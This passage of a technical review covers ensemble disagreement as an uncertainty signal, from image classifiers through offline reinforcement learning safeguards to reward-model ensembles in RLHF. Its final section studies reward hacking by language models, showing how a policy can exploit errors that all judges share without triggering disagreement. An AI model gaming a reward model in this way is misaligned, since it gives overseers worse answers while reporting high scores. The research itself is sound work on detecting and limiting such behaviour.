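One remedy is to give each member its own opinion about inputs without data. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add a fixed random function pₖ to each member. The recipe for member k is:

1. Draw a random network pₖ and never train it.
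2. Make a perturbed copy Dₖ of the training data, by adding noise or resampling.
3. Train a second network f so that the sum f + pₖ has a low loss on Dₖ.
4. Use the sum as the member's prediction.

On the training data, f learns to cancel the errors in pₖ. Away from that data, the cancellation may fail, and the members then disagree. For linear models with Gaussian noise, a version of this procedure gives exact samples from the Bayesian posterior.

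Suppose every training target is 0 for x between 0 and 1, and two members have the priors 0.5x and −0.5x. Their trainable parts learn −0.5x and 0.5x on that interval. If the trainable parts stay flat beyond x = 1, the members predict 1.5 and −1.5 at x = 4. If the trainable parts continue as straight lines, they still cancel the priors, and both members predict 0. Whether the members disagree outside the training interval therefore depends on how their trainable parts extrapolate. A prior that is a random neural network is harder to cancel exactly than a straight line.

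Osband and colleagues tested priors on exploration, where a program must try unfamiliar actions to find rare rewards. In a task of balancing a pole that starts out hanging, only the ensemble with priors earned a positive reward. *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2022) reports that priors also improve an ensemble's joint predictions, meaning its probabilities for several labels at once. Neither result shows how well an ensemble with priors detects unknown classes compared with a plain ensemble.

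### Training members to disagree on unlabelled images

Agree to Disagree, the method of Pagliardini and colleagues, trains the first member normally. The second must fit the same training data but contradict the first on a separate set of unlabelled images:

loss = training loss + α × average of −ln(p₁q₂ + p₂q₁)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the first member's probabilities for two classes, q₁ and q₂ are the second member's, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The expression in brackets is the chance that labels drawn from the two members differ. If both members give "cat" a probability of 0.95, the penalty is 2.35. If the second member gives "cat" 0.05 instead, the penalty falls to 0.10. With more than two classes, the method keeps one member's predicted class separate and groups all the others into a single class.

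In the digit-and-vehicle example, suppose the unlabelled images include zeros above trucks. If the second member also used the digit, it would agree with the first, so training it to disagree encourages it to use the vehicle. The table shows accuracy when the harder feature determines the label, and on tissue images from a new hospital. For Agree to Disagree, the table gives the accuracy of whichever of the two members did better on validation data.

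| Test | Ordinary network | Disagreement on unlabelled test images | Disagreement on other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit with clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit with vehicle | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Tissue from a new hospital | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

Pagliardini and colleagues also repeated the CIFAR-100 test, using the five remaining CIFAR-10 classes as disagreement images. Most of the new ensemble's probabilities were below 0.7, while accuracy on familiar images fell only from 92% to 91.2%. They did not report an AUROC.

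*Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang, 2022) starts with a trained classifier and a batch of unlabelled images, some from familiar classes and some from new ones. It fine-tunes several copies of the classifier on the correctly labelled data plus the whole batch, with every image in the batch given the same label. The label differs between copies, such as "cat" for one and "dog" for another.

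Each copy learns its artificial label quickly for the new classes, because no labelled example contradicts it. For a familiar ship, the label "cat" conflicts with all the labelled ships, so the copy takes longer to learn it. Țifrea and colleagues stop training when validation accuracy peaks, before the copies learn these wrong labels. The copies then agree on ships and disagree on the new classes. The alarm score is the average distance between pairs of members, which for two members is

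½ Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ|

The table gives AUROC when half of a dataset's classes are known and the other half are new. The third column shows results for a control, a single classifier trained only to separate the training images from the unlabelled batch.

| Dataset | Plain ensemble of five | Training-or-batch classifier | Regularised disagreement, three members |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
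| CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.81 |

To catch 95% of the CIFAR-10 images from new classes, the plain ensemble would also flag 61% of the images from familiar classes, and regularised disagreement would flag 43%. Regularised disagreement had an advantage in this comparison because half of its unlabelled batch came from the classes it had to detect. Judging by the control, access to such a batch can account for about half of the improvement on CIFAR-10. On the other two datasets, the control did worse than the plain ensemble, so the batch alone was not enough to improve detection.

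### Disagreement without a separate dataset

Rubinstein and colleagues remove the need for unlabelled images by making members disagree on hard training examples. They add the Agree to Disagree penalty to the ordinary loss and weight it for each example n by

αₙ = (ensemble's loss on example n) / (average loss in the batch)²

If the average loss is 0.5, an example with a loss of 2 gets a weight of 8 and an easy one with a loss of 0.1 gets 0.4. Early in training, when the average might be 5, an example with a loss of 5 gets only 0.2, so the penalty stays weak until the members have learned something. Applying the penalty to one random pair of members per batch reduces computation.

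The detection score is the highest probability that any member gives each class, averaged over the classes. The sum of these maximums is roughly the number of distinct predictions. With two classes, the sum is 1.9 if one member gives "cat" 0.95 and the other gives it 0.05, and 1 if both give it 0.95. The sum is also 1 if both give it 0.50, so like mutual information, the score ignores uncertainty that the members share.

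| Ensemble of five and score | Accuracy on ImageNet | AUROC, iNaturalist | AUROC, OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, averaged confidence | 85.5% | 0.958 | 0.911 |
| Plain, distinct predictions | 85.5% | 0.592 | 0.589 |
| Varied training settings, averaged confidence | 85.5% | 0.969 | 0.923 |
| Agree to Disagree, distinct predictions | 85.2% | 0.971 | 0.939 |
| Hard training examples, distinct predictions | 82.9% | 0.977 | 0.941 |

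The new method detects unknown classes best, but it lowers accuracy by 2.6 points. Agree to Disagree, with artistic renditions as its disagreement images, detects them almost as well without that loss. Varying the training settings alone achieves about half the improvement on iNaturalist and two fifths on OpenImage-O.

Other ways of diversifying members have had mixed results. *Greedy Bayesian Posterior Approximation with Deep Ensembles* (2021) reports small gains over plain ensembles on CIFAR-10 and none on CIFAR-100. Saliency-based diversification also added little on photographs.

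### Too much disagreement, or the wrong kind

The members still agree on new classes if training induces too little disagreement, but too much makes them disagree on familiar images as well, which causes more false alarms. If Țifrea and colleagues had let training continue, the members would have learned to disagree about a familiar ship, with one labeling it "cat" and another "dog", as they do with images from a new class.

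Rubinstein and colleagues found a severe case of this problem with corrupted photographs. The version that best detected strong corruption had an AUROC of 0.894, compared with 0.835 for the plain ensemble's confidence. But its five members gave five different answers even on ordinary photographs, and its accuracy was 1.0%, so it could be used only as a separate detector alongside a working classifier.

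Pagliardini and colleagues warn that a member can also learn to disagree without learning a second useful feature, because it may be easier to tell the disagreement images from the training images. Its predictions can then differ from the first member's on the disagreement images and match them everywhere else. For example, if the disagreement images are all drawings, the members may still agree on a photograph of a fox.

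Findings differ on how much the choice of images matters. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) compares Agree to Disagree with a related method and finds that accuracy depends heavily on how often the shortcut still works in the unlabelled data. Neither method is best in every case. Rubinstein and colleagues report that the choice of images had little effect on their ImageNet results, perhaps because the members shared a strong pretrained network.

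Hein and colleagues trained single networks, not ensembles, to have low confidence on noise, including noise altered to raise confidence. The low confidence transferred unevenly to other images. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, average confidence fell from 1.000 to 0.112 on the altered noise and from 0.800 to 0.263 on house numbers, but stayed at 0.764 on CIFAR-100.

Using unlabelled examples of the actual shift avoids much of this difficulty, but the user must have such examples. Țifrea and colleagues suggest that a hospital could collect a week's X-rays and fine-tune the ensemble on them to find a new disease. This might detect an outbreak once the week is over, but it would not flag the first patient on arrival. They also say that their method does not suit very rare anomalies, because the batch must contain at least a few of them.

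### Testing a disagreement alarm

Anyone who uses disagreement to flag likely mistakes can measure how many confident mistakes it misses. The first step is to set the disagreement threshold on familiar data, for example so that it flags 5% of familiar inputs. The next is to test it on several kinds of shift that were not used to train the members, induce disagreement or set the threshold. Holding out a few images from a kind of shift already used is not enough.

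The inputs to select from each kind are those that the ensemble gets wrong although its members are individually confident, with top probabilities that average at least 0.9. The selection should use the members' own confidence instead of the ensemble's. Five members' probabilities for the same class can average 0.9 only if each is at least 0.5, so selecting by the ensemble's confidence would leave out the sharp disagreements that the alarm is meant to catch.

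Finally, count the selected errors that raise no alarm. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Held-out shift | Confident errors | Missed by the alarm | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy blur | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| New camera | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Unknown animals | 100 | 90 | 90% |

The pooled miss rate is 45%, but the alarm is nearly useless for unknown animals. Testing a Mahalanobis score from one member at the same 5% false-alarm rate would show whether a detector that needs less compute catches more of the same errors. If the alarm misses none of 60 independent errors, its true miss rate could still be about 5%, so even a perfect result on a small sample needs caution.

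## Planners and policies that exploit errors the ensemble does not flag

A classifier receives a blurred photograph or a picture of a fox regardless of how well it handles the image. But a program that uses a network's predictions to decide what to do compares many options and picks the one with the best predicted outcome, either because that option is good or because the network overrates it. An alarm based on ensemble disagreement may give little protection even if it misses only a few overrated options, because the program tends to choose those.

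### Learning to act from recorded data

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, to maximize reward over time. For a simulated walking robot, the state consists of the positions and speeds of its joints, the actions are the forces applied to them, and the reward is mostly forward speed. Offline reinforcement learning trains the policy only on a fixed dataset of recorded states, actions and rewards, without testing new actions. This suits areas such as medicine and driving, where trial and error is dangerous.

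One approach first trains a dynamics model, a network that predicts the next state and the reward from the current state and action. Feeding its predictions back into it simulates a sequence of steps, called a rollout, and a policy can train on these rollouts instead of real experience. But the model is reliable only for states and actions similar to the recorded ones, and no new data is collected to correct its errors elsewhere. A policy can therefore learn behaviour that earns a high reward in the model but a low one in reality, which researchers call model exploitation.

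The usual safeguard is to train an ensemble of dynamics models and subtract a penalty wherever the ensemble is uncertain:

penalised reward = predicted reward − λ × uncertainty

The number λ sets how heavily uncertainty counts against an action.

### Why search finds the errors that remain

Suppose a planner considers 10,000 plans and greatly overrates 500 of them. The ensemble flags 99% of those 500, and the planner discards them, leaving five overrated plans. The planner then picks the plan with the highest predicted reward. Because the five overrated plans score highest, it picks one of them, even though a plan drawn at random from those remaining would almost certainly not be one of the five.

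Searching more plans can cancel the benefit of a higher detection rate. If the ensemble catches each overrated plan independently with a probability of 99%, the chance that it catches all 500 overrated plans is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%. Raising the detection rate to 99.9% increases that chance to 61%. If the planner then searches ten times as many plans, with the same proportion overrated, the chance of catching every overrated plan falls back to 0.7%.

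The example is pessimistic because it assumes that every overrated plan outscores every sound one. When prediction errors are small compared with the real differences between plans, the winning plan may be slightly overrated but still good.

The remaining errors are also not a random sample. Suppose three dynamics models each predict the total reward of three plans, and for each plan the planner subtracts twice the standard deviation of the models' predictions.

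| Plan | True reward | Predictions | Average | Standard deviation | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 10 | 9, 10, 11 | 10 | 0.8 | 8.4 |
| Overrated, members disagree | 3 | 5, 13, 30 | 16 | 10.4 | −4.8 |
| Overrated, members agree | 3 | 14, 15, 16 | 15 | 0.8 | 13.4 |

The penalty makes the planner pick the third plan instead of the second, but the third is just as bad. The planner maximises the penalised score, so it favours plans with high predicted reward and low disagreement. A plan has both when all the members overestimate its reward in the same way.

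### MOPO and MOReL

Two methods from 2020 turned the penalty into a standard tool. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, prove that a large enough penalty makes the model safe to optimise. The gap between a policy's total reward in the model and in reality is a sum of the effects of one-step prediction errors along the rollout. If the uncertainty estimate is at least as large as the model's error for every state and action, and λ is large enough, the penalty outweighs all those effects. A policy's total reward in the penalised model is then a lower bound on its real total reward. It also follows that, for every policy π,

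real reward of the learned policy ≥ real reward of π − 2λ × (total uncertainty along π's rollouts)

If some policy has a true return of 100, its rollouts have a total uncertainty of 2, and λ is 5, then the learned policy should have a true return of at least 80.

The proof excludes the third plan in the table by assumption, since it requires the uncertainty estimate to cover errors that all the members share. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate they use in practice has no such guarantee. Each member predicts a bell curve for the next state and reward, and MOPO's penalty is the largest spread that any member predicts:

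u(s, a) = maxᵢ ‖σᵢ(s, a)‖

where σᵢ holds member i's predicted standard deviations for state s and action a. This is a measure of the members' individual uncertainty, and it ignores disagreement between their means. If two members predict speeds of 1 and 5 metres per second, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, the penalty is based on 0.1.

Yu and colleagues compared this penalty with one based on disagreement, the largest distance between any member's mean prediction and the ensemble's average. They used recorded data from two simulated robots, the two-legged runner HalfCheetah and the walker Walker2d. They also built two tasks that require learning new behaviour from data on running straight ahead. In one, the runner must jump, and in the other, a four-legged "ant" must run at a 30-degree angle. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of total reward over six training runs.

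| Penalty | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Jumping | Running at an angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted spread | 6,406 ± 35 | 1,916 ± 611 | 4,017 ± 144 | 2,531 ± 137 |
| Disagreement | 6,449 ± 115 | 1,924 ± 752 | 3,577 ± 461 | 2,256 ± 288 |
| None | 6,409 ± 429 | 1,421 ± 359 | −981 ± 5,625 | 19 ± 49 |

The two penalties performed equally well on the standard data, but the one based on the members' own uncertainty did somewhat better on the tasks that require new behaviour. Similarly, Xia and Bouganis found that average member entropy detected out-of-distribution inputs better than mutual information did in image classifiers.

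Yu and colleagues write that both penalties do significantly better than none. This is clear on the two new tasks, but on the HalfCheetah data the unpenalised version scored just as high on average and only varied more between runs. They also tried penalising the model's true error, which an experimenter can measure in a simulator. This version scored 6,984 on the HalfCheetah data but only 3,819 on the jumping task, so MOPO's rough estimate did nearly as well on the jumping task.

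Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, use disagreement and a hard limit. They train four dynamics models and compute the largest distance between any two of their predictions:

disc(s, a) = maxᵢⱼ ‖fᵢ(s, a) − fⱼ(s, a)‖

where fᵢ(s, a) is the next state that member i predicts. For the two speed predictions of 1 and 5, this is 4. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the rollout moves to an artificial state called HALT, which it can never leave and where every step has a reward of −κ. With a discount factor of 0.99, meaning that each later step counts 1% less than the one before, a κ of 1 adds up to a loss of 100. MOPO's softer penalty lets a policy take a few risky actions and return to familiar states. MOReL ends the rollout at the first one.

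Kidambi and colleagues also trained policies in a learned model without a safeguard. At first, these did surprisingly well, matching earlier offline methods approximately. But on three of the four simulated robots, their real performance could fall quickly after a few hundred rounds of training, while MOReL's stayed stable. The reward MOReL predicted in its pessimistic model never substantially exceeded the reward the policy actually earned, so the threshold seems to have missed few harmful errors on these tasks.

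Data quality mattered at least as much as the safeguard. When the same amount of data came from an untrained policy instead of a partly trained one, MOReL's total reward fell from 3,642 to 2,354 on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and from 3,663 to 1,001 on the ant. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes MOReL as the canonical method of this kind.

### Uncertainty on rollouts from exploitative policies

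In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) ran two tests of whether these penalties detect the errors that policies exploit. The first used the models on data recorded under other policies. For the second, they trained policies inside the model without a penalty and kept those whose predicted reward most exceeded their real reward. They then replayed these policies' rollouts in the simulator one step at a time to measure the model's true error.

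The table gives the rank correlation between each penalty and the true error, first on other policies' data and then on the exploitative rollouts. The ensemble standard deviation measures total uncertainty, including disagreement.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted spread (MOPO) | 0.78 → 0.58 | 0.71 → 0.73 |
| Largest pairwise disagreement (MOReL) | 0.79 → 0.58 | 0.77 → 0.75 |
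| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 → 0.61 | 0.79 → 0.79 |

All three penalties became much less accurate on the exploitative rollouts on HalfCheetah, but not on Hopper. Exploitation can therefore make uncertainty estimates much less accurate, but it doesn't always, and two simulated robots are too few to say when to expect it.

Even the second test may be too easy, because the policies were trained without a penalty and so were not pushed towards errors that a penalty misses. Training against a penalty does push a policy towards those errors, so anyone relying on a penalty should repeat the measurement on rollouts from the penalised policy.

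Lu and colleagues also compared how well the penalties detect large model errors and how well they detect states and actions far from the recorded data. For the most extreme 10% of steps, the ensemble standard deviation had an AUROC of 0.90 for model error and 0.79 for distance. The model was sometimes accurate far from its data, and the penalty could then be low. This helps planning, because a penalty on distance alone would rule out good plans that the model predicts correctly. It also means that a low penalty does not guarantee that a plan stays close to the data.

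The AUROC for detecting the largest 1% of model errors was 0.93, but this overstates how well they were detected, because the average precision was only 0.25. Average precision is roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over thresholds, so most alarms were for smaller errors.

The settings strongly affected the final policies. Lu and colleagues used the ensemble standard deviation as the penalty, with longer rollouts and the same settings for every task. They reached an average score of 49.0 on twelve datasets from D4RL, a standard benchmark on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. This was 43% better than MOPO. Tuning the settings for each dataset raised the average to 65.2. On one Hopper dataset, tuning raised the score with MOPO's own penalty from 25 to 106. A bad result for a penalised ensemble may therefore reflect its settings more than its uncertainty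 estimates.

### One autoregressive model against an ensemble

In the debate over image classifiers, Abe and colleagues argued that a better single network can replace an ensemble. Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl (2024), in *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar case for dynamics models. An ordinary dynamics model predicts all the numbers that describe the next state separately. An autoregressive one predicts them in order, using each to help predict the next:

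p(s′ | s, a) = p(s′₁ | s, a) × p(s′₂ | s′₁, s, a) × …

This helps when the numbers depend on one another. For example, if a state includes the sine and cosine of a joint's angle, knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other.

They trained policies with MOPO's method on four Hopper datasets. The single model's penalty was its own predicted standard deviation. For the ensemble, they chose the best of three penalties, including MOPO's and MOReL's. The table gives D4RL scores, with MOReL's published results for comparison.

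| Source of the data | Autoregressive model | Their ensemble | MOReL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 31.3 | 32.0 | 53.6 |
| Half-trained policy | 67.0 | 14.1 | 95.4 |
| Half-trained policy's whole training history | 70.6 | 29.0 | 93.6 |
| Half-trained and expert policies | 64.2 | 32.1 | 108.7 |

The single autoregressive model did much better than the ensemble on three datasets and about equally well on the fourth. Its one-step predictions were also better calibrated. On the data from the half-trained policy, the largest gap between predicted and observed frequencies was 0.06 for the autoregressive model, 0.12 for an ordinary single model and 0.23 for the ensemble, whose predicted errors were too large. Benechehab and colleagues suggest that each member already had about the right variance, and that disagreement between members added to it. Averaging calibrated classifiers similarly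 produces underconfident predictions.

The autoregressive model's advantage didn't extend to longer predictions. On the untrained policy's data, it explained 50% of the variation in the state after ten steps, while the ensemble explained 94%.

This is good evidence that a policy can do well without any disagreement signal. It is weaker evidence against ensembles, because MOReL is an ensemble method and scored higher on all four datasets. That comparison isn't exact, partly because MOReL's models also received the robot's forward speed. But the tuned ensembles of Lu and colleagues also scored 69, 91 and 106 on older versions of the last three datasets, so the ensemble in this study was probably weak. Each result averages only three training runs on one simulated robot, and Benechehab and colleagues used real rewards to select the best policy from each run.

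### Ensembles of value functions

Many offline methods have no dynamics model. They learn a value function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. For each recorded step, the network trains towards a target that includes its own estimate for the next state s′:

target = r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the recorded reward, γ is the discount factor and a′ is the action that the policy would take next. If the dataset contains nothing like a′, the estimated value of a′ may be far too high. The policy then learns to prefer that action, and the target spreads the error to the value estimates for earlier states.

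In *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, An, Moon and colleagues (2021) found that taking the lowest estimate from many value networks works well as a safeguard. If the estimates follow a bell curve, the lowest is on average about 0.6 standard deviations below the mean for two networks, 1.6 for ten and 3.0 for 500. Taking the minimum therefore penalizes disagreement, and the penalty grows slowly with the size of the ensemble. The method needed 200 to 500 networks on some Hopper datasets.

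They attribute this to networks whose value estimates change in the same way as the action changes. Suppose two networks both give a recorded action a value of 5. If both estimates rise by 2 when the action changes slightly, the minimum of the two is 7. If one rises by 2 and the other falls by 2, the minimum is 3. When all the networks have similar slopes, a policy can move away from the data in some directions without the networks disagreeing.

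Their method, EDAC, penalizes similarity between these slopes during training. It needed fewer than 50 networks on the Hopper data. On 18 datasets from simulated robots, its average score was 85.2, close to the 84.5 that larger ensembles scored without the penalty. An earlier method that lowers the estimated value of all unfamiliar actions scored 73.7. The penalty helped more on a small dataset of 25 human demonstrations with a robotic hand, where it raised the score from 9.5 to 52.1.

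EDAC trains all its networks on one shared target, which includes the minimum of their estimates. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) shows that shared pessimistic targets can raise the estimates they are meant to lower. This happens because networks generalise from one action to another, and lowering the target for one action can raise the estimate for another.

Suppose random initialization gives the networks' value estimates a standard deviation of 1 for action A and 3 for action B, and every point subtracted from B's value raises A's by half a point. With a shared target, subtracting one standard deviation lowers B by 3, which raises A by 1.5. Subtracting A's own standard deviation lowers A by only 1, so the net effect of pessimism is to raise A's value by 0.5. If each network trains towards its own target instead, the planner subtracts the standard deviation of the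 final estimates, which for A is √(1² + 1.5²) ≈ 1.8 if the errors are independent. A standard deviation is never negative, so subtracting it can't raise A's value.

Shared targets gave at least one action such a bonus in 221 of 1,000 randomly generated problems with linear models. The effect also appeared in practice, in a benchmark where a simulated ant must cross a maze and the policy has to combine pieces of recorded paths that mostly led elsewhere. Shared targets failed completely on these tasks. With independent targets, 64 networks scored 72.6 and 71.4 on the two large-maze tasks, and four networks scored 46.8 and 58.2. The best earlier method cited scored 39.6 and 47.5.

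On easier running tasks, a shared minimum over four networks did as well as independent targets. When Ghasemipour and colleagues increased the number of networks to 64, the shared minimum did much worse on 7 of 12 datasets. An and colleagues, however, had found that more networks helped. The studies used different training set-ups, so it's unclear which result is more typical.

Ensembles that save compute by sharing most of their weights between members failed in the mazes under most settings. When the data came from a narrow range of behaviour, such as expert demonstrations alone, even fully separate networks needed an extra penalty that lowers the value of the policy's actions relative to the recorded ones. Ghasemipour and colleagues explain that an ensemble can't evaluate bad actions if the data contain none.

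### Ensembles of reward models

Developers often fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers with a high predicted reward. Beyond some point, the predicted reward keeps rising while the answers get worse. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, mentions repetitive, overly long and stylistically exaggerated answers as typical results.

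Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles of five reward models. To avoid the expense of human judges, they used a much larger reward model and treated its scores as the true quality. They compared three ways of combining the five predicted rewards: the average, the lowest, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

Suppose all five models give good answers a reward of 3, but give one bad answer 2, 2, 2, 2 and 12. The bad answer has a higher average reward, 4, but a lower minimum, 2, so ranking answers by their minimum reward puts it below the good ones. If all five models give the bad answer 12, none of the three methods helps.

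In the simplest experiment, the language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each question and the ensemble chose the best, much as in the example with 10,000 plans. Scoring answers by the ensemble's minimum or with a variance penalty led to no visible overoptimisation, even when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong. Scoring by the plain average did lead to overoptimisation with the wrong labels. Answers that all five models overrated were therefore too rare, or not overrated enough, to make the choice noticeably worse in this set-up.

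Reinforcement learning was a harder test, because it changes the language model itself instead of choosing among its existing answers. The minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation but didn't remove it. To remove it, Coste and colleagues also had to subtract

β × ln(probability of the answer now / its probability before training)

from the reward, which keeps the language model close to where it started. With an ensemble, β = 0.01 was enough and cost almost nothing in quality. A single reward model needed β = 0.2, and quality suffered. The ensemble thus made a much looser constraint sufficient, just as the value networks of Ghasemipour and colleagues sometimes needed help from a penalty that kept the policy near the data.

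All five reward models started from the same pretrained language model and differed only in the random initialization of their output layer and the order of the training data. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) compared such ensembles with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. Both kinds did better than single reward models, and the separately pretrained ensembles did better than those that shared pretraining. But some forms of reward hacking persisted even with separate pretraining, because all the members made similar errors.

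Pretraining each member separately takes a lot of compute, and much of the later work avoids it. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) attaches several output layers to one shared network and uses the lowest reward. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which members with small trainable additions throughout the network resisted reward hacking better than members with only separate output layers. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes estimating uncertainty from one reward model instead of an ensemble. However, ensemble members that share more of their weights are also likely to share more of their errors.

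*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the members' errors are independent and average to zero, their effect on the trained policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n members. It also proves that if the members share a bias, adding more of them brings the policy closer to the one that is best under the biased reward.

Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on school mathematics problems, with a reward based on how likely four evaluators were to approve its solutions. The evaluators were the model itself and three models from other families. Accuracy rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising. The reward averaged the evaluators' scores with no penalty for disagreement, the method that also did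 worst for Coste and colleagues, so using the minimum score might have delayed the fall in accuracy.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that disagreement between judges reveals only the errors specific to each judge, and that more judges with correlated errors add little information. If each judge's error has a variance of 1 and any two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of M judges has an error variance of

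0.5 + 0.5 / M

This is 0.6 for five judges and 0.505 for a hundred. The remaining 0.5 is error that all the judges share, and a policy can exploit it without causing any disagreement.
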